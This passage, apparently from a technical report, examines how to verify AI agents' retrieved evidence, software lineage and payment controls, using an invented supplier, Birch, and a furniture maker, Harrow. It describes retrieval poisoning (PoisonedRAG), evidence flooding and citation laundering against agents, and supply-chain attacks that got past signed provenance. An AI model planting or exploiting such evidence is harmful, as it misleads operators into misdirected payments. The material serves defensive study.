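The simplest proof lets the client repeat the search. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a search over twelve vectors examines seven. The host sends those seven with their links, plus four hashes. The client uses these to rebuild the signed root, then repeats the search and checks that it gets the same answer. With vectors of 3,072 numbers, such a proof was 77.61 megabytes, 93% of it raw vectors.

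VIDA sends a short commitment for each vector and one combined proof that the distances are correct. Over a simulated 4G connection, a query took 0.63 seconds, compared with 16.7 seconds for an earlier system that sends the vectors themselves. Preparing the index took 5.5 times as long on average, but the data's owner does this only once.

VIDA assumes that the data's owner is honest and only the host may cheat. Atlas and *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) are designed for a provider that controls both the data and the search. The provider publishes a commitment to its index, then uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its private data.

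| System | Data | Time for one query |
|---|---|---|
| VIDA | Vectors of 3,072 numbers | 0.63 s, including transfer over 4G |
| Atlas | 1 million vectors of 128 numbers | 0.80 s to prove |
| Atlas | 100 million vectors of 128 numbers | 1.98 s to prove |
| Atlas | 1 million vectors of 960 numbers | 36.66 s to prove |
| Atlas | Text passages for answering questions | 13.3 s to prove |
| V3DB | 1 million vectors of 128 numbers | 29.2 s to prove |

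The V3DB time comes from Avramov and colleagues' comparison, and at that setting V3DB found the true closest match for only half of the queries. Atlas's proving time rises little with a hundred times as many vectors, but it rises much more when each vector is longer, and longer vectors also needed a wider search. Shortening the text vectors to 128 numbers cut Atlas's proving time from 13.3 to 4.3 seconds and made the answers somewhat worse. For the Atlas rows with a stated number of vectors, the researchers chose settings that found the true closest match for more than 90% of queries, so some queries could still miss it and come with a valid proof.

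In V3DB, by Qiu and colleagues, the provider proves only the searches that somebody challenges. This suits an agent that pays thousands of invoices and has a few disputes, provided the agent records which commitment each search used and the provider keeps the old indexes. V3DB doesn't settle which commitment is current or what happens if the provider refuses to prove a search. A contract could treat refusal as a failed check.

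None of these proofs shows that the index is fair. A provider could leave out Birch's true notice before committing to the index. With Atlas, the provider could also include the notice but give it no incoming links, so the search would never reach it. Qiu and colleagues also do not cover the step that turns the query into a vector, so whoever performs that step could steer the search.

### Notarising a web page

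Agents also read ordinary websites, most of which don't sign their pages. A saved copy of an encrypted session won't convince an outsider either, because both ends share its keys. TLSNotary, an open-source project, addresses this by splitting the agent's half of the keys with a second party. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes this arrangement for AI agents:

1. The agent's side connects to the website together with a notary. Neither can complete the session alone.
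2. They exchange data with the site, but only the agent's side can read it.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the full exchange.
4. The agent's side later reveals selected parts, which a supplier can check against the notary's signature and the website's public key.

Only someone who took part in a TLSNotary session can rely on the protocol without trust assumptions. Its developers claim that it has none, but TLSNotary (2026) explains elsewhere that anyone who wasn't in the session has to trust whoever was. A supplier who sees the evidence a year later is relying on the notary not to have colluded with the operator.

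TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) presents a faster version, which passes the encrypted traffic through the verifier while the agent's side keeps the keys. It is about ten times faster on real connections, which matters because the website may drop the connection if the joint computation takes too long. However, TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode* acknowledges that an attacker who can redirect the verifier's connection to a fake site can deceive the verifier. According to *TrustedARI* (2026), when an agent's requests go through a routing service, the notary method may also expose the plaintext to the router or need proofs about the whole exchange, which require too many resources.

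The software is also unfinished. PSE, the Ethereum research group that develops it, planned a production release for the second half of 2026 and had paused work on supporting TLS 1.3, the latest version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

Even a perfect notarisation covers only what the site sent in one session. The site may show other visitors something different. The operator can also notarise ten visits and present only the one that helps its case, or hide a damaging sentence on the page.

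### Retrieved, authentic, true, influential

Suppose the agent paid Birch's £900 after finding a notice with a new account number. A record of the notice might settle any of four questions:

- Was it retrieved? The retriever's log or the model provider's copy can show this.
- Is it authentic? Birch's signature or a notarised visit to Birch's website can show where it came from.
- Is it true? A genuine notice can still be wrong, so somebody has to check with Birch's bank, or ring Birch on a number they already had.
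- Did it influence the payment? The model may have taken the account number from an old invoice and cited the notice afterwards.

To test for influence, an auditor can remove a passage, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. ProvenAI does this for questions that need facts from more than one document. It retrieves ten documents, saves the answer, then runs the model ten more times with a different document missing each time. Document i gets the score

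φᵢ = 0.8 Δaᵢ + 0.2 Δcᵢ

where Δaᵢ measures how much the answer's words change when the document is missing, and Δcᵢ how much the citations change. Both run from 0 to 1. Documents that score at or above the median for their question generally count as influential.

Faizan and Alharthi switched off the influence test for the full test of 7,405 questions because eleven runs per question would have taken about ten times as much compute. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered 53.53% of the questions correctly, and its citations scored 71.55% against the benchmark's list of supporting documents. The model often cited the right documents and still got the answer wrong. The citation score compares only titles, so it doesn't measure whether the cited text supported the answer.

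The evidence on influence is one worked example. The model was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered yes and cited only the two right documents. By ProvenAI's measure, one of the two had little influence, and seven of the eight uncited documents were influential. Faizan and Alharthi call this mismatch the citation-influence gap.

The example may show only that a small model's output is unstable, not that seven uncited documents informed the answer. The ten documents' scores averaged 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so each document scored at least about 0.65. Removing any of them, even one labelled as having little influence, changed the output a lot.

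The score can also miss a document's influence. Removing a document might cut a word's probability from 90% to 60%, but the model would still choose that word and the answer wouldn't change. Faizan and Alharthi wanted to compare these probabilities directly, but their software didn't provide them.

### Planted, flooded and official-looking evidence

An attacker who can't forge Birch's signature may still be able to add documents to the store the agent searches. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Wei Zou and colleagues planted five false passages for each target question among millions of genuine ones, and the models gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. In one version of the attack, each passage began with the target question, so the search ranked it highly. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

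A retriever's log can faithfully record such an attack without revealing that anything is wrong. The proofs of similarity search pass too, because the host ran the search correctly on an index that contained the planted passages. The influence test may also fail. If five passages give the same false account number and an auditor removes one, the other four still produce the same answer, so each seems to have no influence. The auditor would have to remove all five together. (Several agreeing passages may of course have a single author.)

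*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tests a defence that controls an agent's actions instead of its answers. VeriWeave sits between the agent and its tools, and allows each action, refuses it or sends it to a person. Each rule lists the types of evidence an action needs, such as an approved change record. An item counts only if it is of the right type and passes checks on its authority, age, signature and consistency with other evidence.

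The tests include two attacks that could also fool a busy person. In "evidence flooding", the attacker submits many weak documents, hoping their number will persuade. VeriWeave's rules require one acceptable item of each type, so ten forum posts can't replace a missing change record. In "citation laundering", the attacker puts official-sounding text in a weak source, such as a forum post stating that "under finance policy 7, payments to Birch need no approval". VeriWeave checks the source's authority as well as the text's wording.

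VeriWeave allowed no unsafe action in 60,000 synthetic cases, which also included forged signatures, outdated evidence and other attacks. With the evidence check removed, 57.15% of the attacks succeeded. Two ordinary access-control methods let through 71.42% and 85.69%. These results show that the evidence check matters within this design, but we can learn little from them about real attacks, because Mohsenzadegan and colleagues wrote both the rules and the correct answers. They also don't report separate success rates for flooding and laundering.

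A second test used 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, and two people decided the correct answers. VeriWeave's decisions matched theirs in 80% of the scenarios, and all 30 of its errors sent a permissible action to a person for review. The decisions of a language model, Gemma 4 31B, matched in 97.3% and also allowed nothing unsafe. VeriWeave therefore gave reviewers extra work without stopping any more unsafe actions than Gemma did, although the test doesn't show how Gemma would handle planted evidence.

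An operator could require a notice signed by Birch, or an entry in the supplier register, before the agent may use a new account number for the payment to Birch. Planted web pages then can't redirect the money, however many there are. They can still mislead the agent when it writes a report on Birch's finances, because VeriWeave checks actions and not the text of an answer.

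## Checking that separate confirmations do not share an origin

If one attacker plants five web pages that give the same false account number for Birch, the pages count as no more than one confirmation. To discover their shared origin, an auditor has to trace each page's lineage, the recorded chain of sources and steps behind a file, model, dataset or answer. Two pieces of evidence have independent lineage when no single party or fault could have produced or altered both.

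### What a shared cause costs

Suppose an operator puts three checks on its invoice-paying agent, and each check misses 10% of bad payments. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given bad payment is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that one fifth of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as an outdated register in which all three look up account numbers. The register defeats all three checks at once on 2% of bad payments, and each check misses another 8% for reasons of its own. The chance that all three miss is then about

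0.02 + 0.08³ = 0.0205

or 2%, which is twenty times higher. Adding a fourth check that uses the same register can't bring this below 2%. Giving one of the three checks a different register would cut it to about 0.3%, even if that check still missed 10% of bad payments.

Safety engineers have used this sum for decades in nuclear plants and railways. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines common cause failures as multiple component failures with shared root causes. Engineers call the shared fraction β, which is 0.2 here. They often estimate it by scoring a checklist about design and operation, so the estimate depends partly on judgment.

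Using separate teams doesn't remove shared causes of failure. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter takes the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that such programs fail independently, using 27 versions written by programmers at two universities. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that each version was extremely reliable, but that several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

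### Who signs each step of a build

Software has the best-developed lineage records. A build turns source code into the package that customers run. The open framework in-toto records the steps as a chain of signed statements. The chain for version 7 of the payment harness might look like this:

1. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which files should pass between them.
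2. A developer finishes the source code and signs a statement with the hash of each file.
3. A build service turns the source into a package and signs a statement with the hashes of what went in and what came out.
4. A customer checks all the signatures, then checks that the hashes leaving the developer's step match those entering the build.

If someone changes a file between the two steps, the hashes won't match. But someone who holds both the developer's key and the build service's key can make them match.

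A build service's statement about where a package came from is worth more than a developer's only if the developer can't control the service. A developer can build a package from any code on a private laptop and sign a statement that it came from the published source. If a service fetches the source itself and signs with its own key, a false statement would require the service's cooperation. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) calls the record of how a package was built its provenance, and grades builds by how well they keep the developer and the build service apart.

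| Build level | What it requires | Who could still falsify the provenance |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Provenance exists | Anyone who handles it |
| L2 | A hosted service runs the build and signs the provenance | A developer or intruder who can influence the build |
| L3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of their reach | Whoever runs the service |

### Valid records of malicious builds

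In 2020, intruders at SolarWinds, which sells network-management software, planted a program on the company's build server. Whenever the server started to build the Orion product, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a back door, then restored the original after the build. SolarWinds signed the finished updates with its genuine key, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The signatures correctly showed that the updates came from SolarWinds, but the company had signed whatever its build server produced.

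Signed provenance might seem to solve this problem, but an attack in 2026 got past that too. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a maker of web-development tools, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. This took six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The packages had valid provenance. In its analysis, SLSA (2026) describes three steps:

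1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the trusted project's permissions.
2. That code planted files in a cache, a store of reusable files, which the release workflow later loaded.
3. During the release, the planted code read the build machine's memory and copied the token that identified the run. The attacker used it to sign and publish the packages.

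The packages' provenance correctly listed the builder (GitHub's hosted service), the source repository, the release workflow and the main branch. Rapid7, a security company, notes that nobody had modified the publishing workflow. A customer who checked for the expected builder, repository and workflow would have accepted the packages. The provenance didn't show that the workflow had loaded an attacker's code from the cache.

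Several reports described the packages as having L3 provenance, but npm's own provenance reaches only L2. The SLSA project argues that a true L3 service would have stopped this attack. It has an interest in defending its top grade, but the argument is sound, because L3 requires that builds cannot poison each other's caches, reach the signing key or influence later builds. Both runs that published malicious packages also ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed runs would have gone off within minutes, without relying on the provenance.

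L3 would not have helped in another attack three weeks later, because even a perfectly isolated service would have built the malicious code it was given. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that on 1 June an attacker used a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account to add the code without review. At least 32 packages were released with valid provenance.

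Version 1.2 of SLSA adds a Source Track, which includes records of how each change entered the source code. Level 2 of the track covers history and provenance, and Level 3 requires continuous enforcement of technical controls. A customer could use these records to reject code that skipped a required review.

### Building the package again elsewhere

A customer can get stronger evidence from someone who rebuilds the package on separate machines. This works best when the build is reproducible, meaning the same source, tools and settings always produce the same bytes. The rebuilder then only has to compare hashes.

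A rebuild would have exposed the SolarWinds back door, because the source repository was clean and the swap happened on one server. It would also have exposed the TanStack packages, because the rebuilder wouldn't have loaded the poisoned cache. It would not have exposed the Red Hat malware, since anyone who built from the malicious source would have got the same package.

Many packages are now reproducible. In a 2025 study, Julien Malka and colleagues rebuilt 709,816 packages from the NixOS Linux distribution's package collection, using snapshots from 2017 to 2023. Depending on the snapshot, between 69% and 91% were bit-for-bit identical, and the rate rose over time. About 15% of the failures happened because the build wrote the current date into the package. A mismatch is therefore usually harmless, so someone has to investigate it before it counts as evidence of tampering.

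Two rebuilders can still share a fault if they use the same compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that secretly adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program. When it compiles its own source code, it adds the code for both tricks to the new copy. The compiler's source code looks clean, and every rebuild with that compiler reproduces the back door exactly.

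David Wheeler's answer, published in 2005, uses a second compiler. Let s be the source code of the suspect compiler A, and let T be a compiler with a different origin.

1. Compile s with T to get a program B. Its bytes differ from A's, because T translates code differently, but it should behave as s specifies.
2. Compile s with B to get C.
3. Compare C with A, which must have been made by compiling s with A itself.

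To test a compiler A that was built by compiling its own source code s, a tester compiles s with a second compiler, T, to get B, then compiles s with B to get C. If A is a faithful build of s and compilation is reproducible, A and B behave the same way, so C is identical to A. If A has Thompson's back door, C lacks it and the two differ. T can have faults, as long as it doesn't contain a matching back door. The test therefore relies on T and A having independent origins, and two compilers from one vendor would be a poor choice. The test also shows only that A matches its source code, so someone still has to read the source.

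### Models, datasets and pictures

A model's publisher can hash its weight files and sign the list of hashes. The signature shows that nobody has changed the weights since, but not what data the model was trained on. Nobody can realistically check that by retraining a large model, because it would cost as much as the first time, and calculations spread over thousands of chips rarely give exactly the same numbers twice.

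Signatures also don't reveal whether two models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the wrong answers of hundreds of models. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which builds on the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87%, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. When vendors don't publish a model's lineage, a comparison like this may be the only clue that two models are related.

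RAND's *Data Provenance* passes on advice to hash documents, sign them and check data against several sources. Checking several sources helps only if they were compiled independently, and datasets are often copied from one another. Two lists of suppliers' addresses may have different publishers and signatures but come from the same old trade register. A useful dataset record therefore lists each upstream dataset and its version, and the upstream datasets' records do the same.

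C2PA can store a picture's history inside the file. Each program that edits the picture can add a signed entry that names the earlier file and lists the changes. If two newspapers publish pictures of a warehouse fire and both histories lead to the same agency photograph, both pictures came from one photographer. But taking a screenshot removes the history, and many websites remove it when someone uploads a file. A missing history therefore isn't a sign of forgery, and two stripped copies of one photograph can look like separate evidence. A complete history can also begin with a false picture, as the one from Nikon's camera did.

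### Agents that check agents

Operators often ask a second model to check the first, or let a panel of models vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such votes are worth with a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The result is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information.

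Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or had no bearing on another. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the number of independent judges they were worth, n_eff, was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. At that correlation, adding judges could never raise n_eff above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges were predicted to reach about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the errors are arguable, because people often disagree on these questions and the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people. But Kohli found a similar n_eff on a different kind of task, choosing the better of two responses.

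In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) ran the same calculation on other panels, some made up of small open-weight models and others of leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Panel | Source | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
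| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models and five small ones | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three leading models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they shared errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models made a panel's errors more varied without always making its verdicts better. The mixed panel of eleven was right on 91.5% of items, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

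Different language models also tend to make the same errors, which makes voting less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

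**Shared vendor.** Choosing a checker that uses a different model may matter more than choosing one from a different vendor. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave pairs of agents 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to the other. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks that at least one failed. Joint failure was less likely when the models differed, but choosing different vendors as well made no further detectable difference. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different providers (0.42) as between three of Google's models (0.40).

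Different models may also notice the same things. *PROBE* (2026) had coding agents look for bugs and ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, nine times. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug that none of the nine runs had found, and an 87% chance of finding one that all nine had. Some bugs are easier to find, but the agents also agreed with each other much more than with the human maintainers, even within one type of bug.

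Not every test finds that models share blind spots. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested models from four vendors on a short specification with five planted defects. In 18 of the 20 pairings of vendor and defect, the model found the defect in every run, and the two exceptions involved different vendors and different defects. This is evidence against a shared blind spot in that document, but the defects were so easy to find that the models had little chance to miss the same one.

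In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small services and tests for them. The services were correct, so the researchers measured the tests on 46 faults planted in reference versions. The builder's own tests caught 85.1% of the faults. The same model did better when it started afresh without the builder's conversation, writing tests that caught 95.4%. GPT-5.5 in the same role caught 85.1%, but the study can't show whether its lower score was due to the different vendor or to GPT-5.5 being less capable at the task.

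Because of a bug, the harness that ran everyone's tests couldn't run those written in one common format, and recorded them as failures on every program, including the correct reference versions. The bug accounted for 282 of the 323 tests first counted as invalid. Adding checkers would have produced more false failures, because all their tests went through the same harness. In one run, the builder correctly objected that the tests had failed because nobody had supplied their arguments.

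Sion and April also want a checker to be independent in management and incentives. The builder's software shouldn't be able to start, configure or stop the checker, and nobody should reward the checker for approving the work.

Even a fixed, non-AI check can share an origin with the work if the same model wrote both. A model that forgets to handle payments in euros may write a harness that skips them and a test that never tries one. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proposes recording which model wrote each check and flagging a match with the model that did the work as a conflict of interest. Nobody has yet measured how many faults this would catch. A related problem may affect Ethereum, a blockchain network that relies on separately written programs so that one bug doesn't affect every machine. *SPECA* (2026) raises the hypothesis, so far unconfirmed, that the teams may independently introduce the same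 bugs if they all use similar AI assistants.

Two honest checkers that read the same false document will give the same false answer. This is how the harness that falsified test results before its model saw them got those results into an outside ledger.

Incident investigators face the same limit. The TanStack attack also hit Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs hired the security firm Mandiant, which found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code delivered to users. Grafana Labs says Mandiant searched Grafana's own logs. Nothing suggests that those logs were wrong, but both companies relied on them, so an intruder who had altered them might have misled both.

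### Tracing each confirmation back

A relying party can find shared origins by working backwards.

1. State the claim and list everything that seems to confirm it.
2. For each confirmation, write down who made it, what they read, which tools and keys they used, and who paid them.
3. Do the same for each thing they read, until you reach a direct observation or someone you have decided to trust.
4. Mark every place where two paths meet. Ask whether a lie or fault there could have produced both confirmations.
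5. Count the smallest number of separate lies or faults that could together account for all the confirmations.

Suppose the operator's agent wants to pay Birch at a new account number, and seven things confirm the number.

| Confirmation | Where it leads |
|---|---|
| Email from Birch | Birch's web and email account |
| Notice on Birch's website | Birch's web and email account |
| Entry in a trade directory | Copied from Birch's website |
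| Search by one agent | The website and the directory |
| Search by another agent with a different model | The same two pages |
| Bank's check of the account holder's name | The bank's own records |
| Call to the phone number on last year's invoice | A person at Birch |

An intruder with the password to Birch's web and email account could have produced the first five confirmations. The bank's records and the phone call have separate origins, so the seven confirmations count as three independent ones. That number depends on who might be lying. A dishonest employee who runs Birch's website and answers its phone could have produced all but the bank's confirmation, which reduces the count to two. If that employee had also opened an account in Birch's name, the bank's check would pass too, and the count would be one.

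Some points shared by the confirmations' routes don't matter. All seven confirmations may have travelled through the same internet provider, but if encryption protected them, the provider couldn't have changed the account number. A checker needs to trace only the path along which a false number could have travelled.

### What independence costs, and why nobody can prove it

Separate checks cost money and raise false alarms. In Sion and April's study, an independent check took between 67,000 and 126,000 tokens per service, on top of the builder's work. Providers charge by the token, which is a short piece of text. Even with the harness bug fixed, the most thorough check would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases if any failed test stopped a release. Someone would have had to read those failures and decide which tests were wrong.

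Testing can reveal a shared cause, but can't rule one out. To be 95% confident that three checks jointly miss fewer than 0.1% of bad payments, an operator would have to try about 3,000 representative bad payments without a joint miss. Showing that they miss fewer than one in a billion, the kind of figure aircraft designers aim for, would take about three billion. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such levels, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for it to be accepted as an axiom.

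An operator can avoid assuming that checks fail independently, but the resulting guarantee is weaker. If each of three checks misses 10% of bad payments and nothing is known about how their misses overlap, the operator can only guarantee that no more than 10% get past all three. Measuring how often two checks miss the same payment can lower this limit. If only 3% of bad payments get past one pair of checks, no more than 3% can get past all three.

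Bhardwaj and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chains of agents in which every agent must succeed. For one four-stage chain, adding measurements of joint success raised the reliability they could guarantee from 24.6% to 41.2%. They also warn against assuming a pattern of dependence where measurements are missing, because if the pattern is wrong, more data will narrow the range around the wrong figure.

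*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that a check which rarely matters overall may be decisive when a panel is almost evenly split, so averages can hide its value. It cites a system that calls a logic solver, a program that works by formal rules, when five models split three to two. Calling the solver only for close votes saves computation, but it doesn't help when all five models make the same mistake.

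In those cases the operator needs a different kind of evidence, such as a phone call, a rebuild or a test that runs the program. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a bug-hunting project in which more than 80 agents endorsed a security flaw that didn't exist, and a single test disproved it.

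## Combining and testing the controls for one deployed agent

Anyone who deploys an agent has to decide which controls each kind of action warrants, since few firms would phone a supplier and rebuild their software before buying a box of screws. They then have to check that the controls work. Take an invented furniture maker, Harrow, whose purchasing agent reads suppliers' offers, obtains approval and pays. It makes about 2,000 purchases a month. About 1,900 are for supplies such as screws and gloves, which cost £25 on average and never more than £500. The other 100 are for timber and machinery, and cost up to £60,000.

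### What Harrow claims, and who could lie

Harrow's directors, insurer and suppliers all rely on the agent's records. Zhao and colleagues include a row in their worksheet for checking a claim that covers what cannot be established even when every record survives. The last column here serves a similar purpose.

| Claim | Who could lie | Control | Trust that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent read every offer that arrived by the deadline | The harness, or a buyer who favours one supplier | An outside mail company's list of offers, matched with the model provider's copy of what the model read | The mail company and the provider; nothing shows that the model compared the offers fairly |
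| The account number belongs to the supplier | An impostor, or whoever planted a web page | A call to a number already on file, and the bank's name check | Whoever answers the phone |
| A manager approved this payee and amount before the payment | The harness, or an administrator who backdates approvals | Approval in the bank's own app, which shows both | The bank, and the manager's attention |
| The log lists every payment | The harness or Harrow | The bank's list of debits, sent straight to Harrow's outside accountant | The bank, the accountant, and Harrow's list of its own accounts |
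| Nobody has rewritten the log | Harrow or an intruder | Checkpoints held outside Harrow | The checkpoint holders, and Harrow for entries since the last checkpoint |

A log with an entry for every payment can still be useless for the fourth claim if the entries lack detail. Zhao and colleagues point out that the minimum audit fields in the IETF's draft on agent identity include the action requested but not details such as its recipient. Each of Harrow's entries needs the payee's account, the amount and the payment reference so the accountant can match it with the bank's list.

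### A cheap version and a strong one

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a signed permission that sorts an agent's actions into three classes: those that go ahead automatically, those that wait for a person's approval, and those that are never allowed. A permission can also set a quota, such as total spending over a period. The system is unfinished and has no test results, but the classes suit Harrow well. Harrow's agent may buy from registered suppliers automatically up to £500, must wait for a manager's approval above that, and may never change a supplier's bank details.

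Racioppi lists the effect of delegation on quotas as an open question. If the agent passed work to two helpers and each had its own copy of a £3,000 quota, they could spend £6,000 between them. Harrow avoids this by giving the agent a separate bank account for small purchases, which never holds more than £3,000. Each morning, the accountant compares the log with the bank's list before topping up the account.

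| | Purchases up to £500 | Payments above £500 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | One signed permission, renewed monthly | A manager approves each payment in the bank's app, and so does a director above £10,000 |
| Payee | Suppliers on the register only | The same, with a phone call before the first payment to any new account |
| Log entry | Written to Harrow's disk before the payment | Accepted by an outside log before the payment |
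| Checkpoint | Emailed to the accountant every night | Signed by outside witnesses before the payment |
| Comparison with the bank | Next morning | Same day, along with the supplier's confirmation |
| If the outside log is down | The agent can spend what is left in the account | The payment waits |

Suppose the extra checks on a large payment take twenty minutes of staff time, which costs £10. Harrow then spends £1,000 a month checking its 100 large payments. Checking the small ones the same way would cost £19,000, two fifths of the £47,500 that Harrow spends on them. The separate account already limits a sudden theft to £3,000, so the checks on small payments would have to prevent more than six such thefts a month to pay for themselves.

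The cheap version is weaker against slow theft. Someone could get a fake supplier onto the register and bill Harrow for gloves that never arrive, and the log would still match the bank's list on every payment. To catch this, Harrow can check deliveries for a random 5% of small purchases. It would then have a 90% chance of checking at least one of 45 fake invoices. But 45 invoices at £500 each come to £22,500, so the sample should favour larger amounts.

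Some agents need less than this. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that checks inside the agent's own process are enough when its actions are few and known in advance, it deals with no outside parties, and nobody else will ever need to be convinced of what it did. Harrow's agent deals with outside suppliers even when it buys gloves, so the simpler version still sends checkpoints to the accountant.

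### What to install first

Harrow should start with controls that prevent losses, because money is hard to recover.

1. Take the bank credentials and signing keys away from the agent and its harness. Give them to a small payment service on a separate machine, and close every other route to the money.
2. Set up the £3,000 account, and move approval of large payments into the bank's app.
3. Have the bank send its list of debits to the accountant, and start comparing.
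4. Make the payment service write its log entry before it pays.
5. Send checkpoints outside, nightly for small purchases and before each large payment.
6. Run the drills described below before raising any limit.

The comparison comes before the checkpoints because witnessing an incomplete log only preserves its gaps. Harrow can leave out remote attestation, since none of its five claims depends on which software is running. It would need attestation if, for example, its insurer covered only one approved version of the harness.

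The first and fourth steps work together. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) sets out conditions under which every lasting change has an earlier log entry. In Harrow's case, only the payment service may hold credentials that can move money, it must get a signed acknowledgement from the log's recorder before each payment, and nobody may have stolen the recorder's key, since a thief could forge acknowledgements. An entry doesn't prove that the payment happened, because the service may crash before making it. The service should therefore log the outcome too, and the bank's list shows whether the payment went through if the log is unclear.

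In Rhodes and Kang's design, a validator certifies a run only if each effect had permission, stayed within its limits and appears in an unbroken signed record. They bound an attacker's chance of getting a certificate for a run that broke these guarantees by

negligible cryptographic terms + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

ε_tc is the chance that an effect escapes the record, ε_dep the chance that a run depended on an input nobody declared, and ε_clock the chance that the recorder's clock went backwards. If Harrow thinks there is a 1% chance that someone leaks the bank credentials and makes an unrecorded payment, the bound can't be better than 1%, however strong the signatures. The conditions also assume an honest recorder, so a supplier who distrusts Harrow needs an outsider to run the recorder.

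### Common errors

The agent often runs under an account that can read the log's signing key. Harrow can test for this by logging in as the agent and trying to read or use the key. Moving the key to a separate signing service stops the agent from copying it, but Harrow's administrators can still use it. Harrow shouldn't run the witness, because the same administrators could then replace the checkpoints that would expose a rewritten log.

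Another mistake is to rely on a verifier supplied only by the logging system's vendor, because the vendor is then vouching for its own product. Oswal and Cadeddu, who work for such a vendor, publish a separate verifier that customers can run without the vendor's systems. While building their system, they found that one verifier had reported itself ready for fifty days without verifying anything, because it treated the absence of errors as a sign of health. Harrow's verifier should instead report how many entries it checked and the latest entry's number. It should also check a deliberately broken log every day and raise an alarm if that log passes.

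Exports can mislead in a similar way. If Harrow exports its March log for the insurer and the export stops at 28 March, every entry in it still verifies. An export should therefore state which period it covers and whether it includes every entry from that period. Oswal and Cadeddu got this completeness field wrong at first. They now insist that it read "false" whenever the software can't determine whether the export is complete.

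Designers may also save time by writing or signing entries after the action. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a compromise in which the system stores each entry before the action but signs it shortly afterwards. They rightly call this a security decision, because someone could change the entry before it is signed. Harrow can accept that risk for a £25 purchase but not for a £60,000 one.

The simplest error is that nobody compares the records. Oswal and Cadeddu also found a set of alerts that nothing was evaluating. Harrow's accountant is unlikely to forget the morning comparison, because the agent runs out of money if it is skipped.

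### What the controls cost to run

The controls add little computing overhead. The best-known figure comes from *Auditable Agents* (April 2026), which reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call, with 95% of calls delayed by at most 14.7 milliseconds and 99% by at most 23.1. The test ran 1,000 consecutive calls through Aegis, a firewall that some of the same researchers built. Aegis extracts the text of each call, sends it to a server, checks it for signs of risk and applies the firm's policy.

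Aegis also signs and hash-chains its records, but the published list of timed steps doesn't include signing or storage. The timing test also didn't cover outside witnesses or the time people take to approve an action. In other tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers picked and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If each of Harrow's purchases took ten tool calls, Aegis would stop about eleven harmless calls every working day at that rate, which would disrupt work far more than the milliseconds of added delay.

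*Governed MCP* (2026) describes a design that checks tool calls in the operating system's kernel. Saving an entry took over a thousand times as long as hashing it, and the designers put off saving one for every decision.

| System | What it timed | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| *Governed MCP* | Adding an entry to a hash chain | 0.73 microseconds |
| *Governed MCP* | Saving an entry to permanent storage before continuing | About 1 millisecond |
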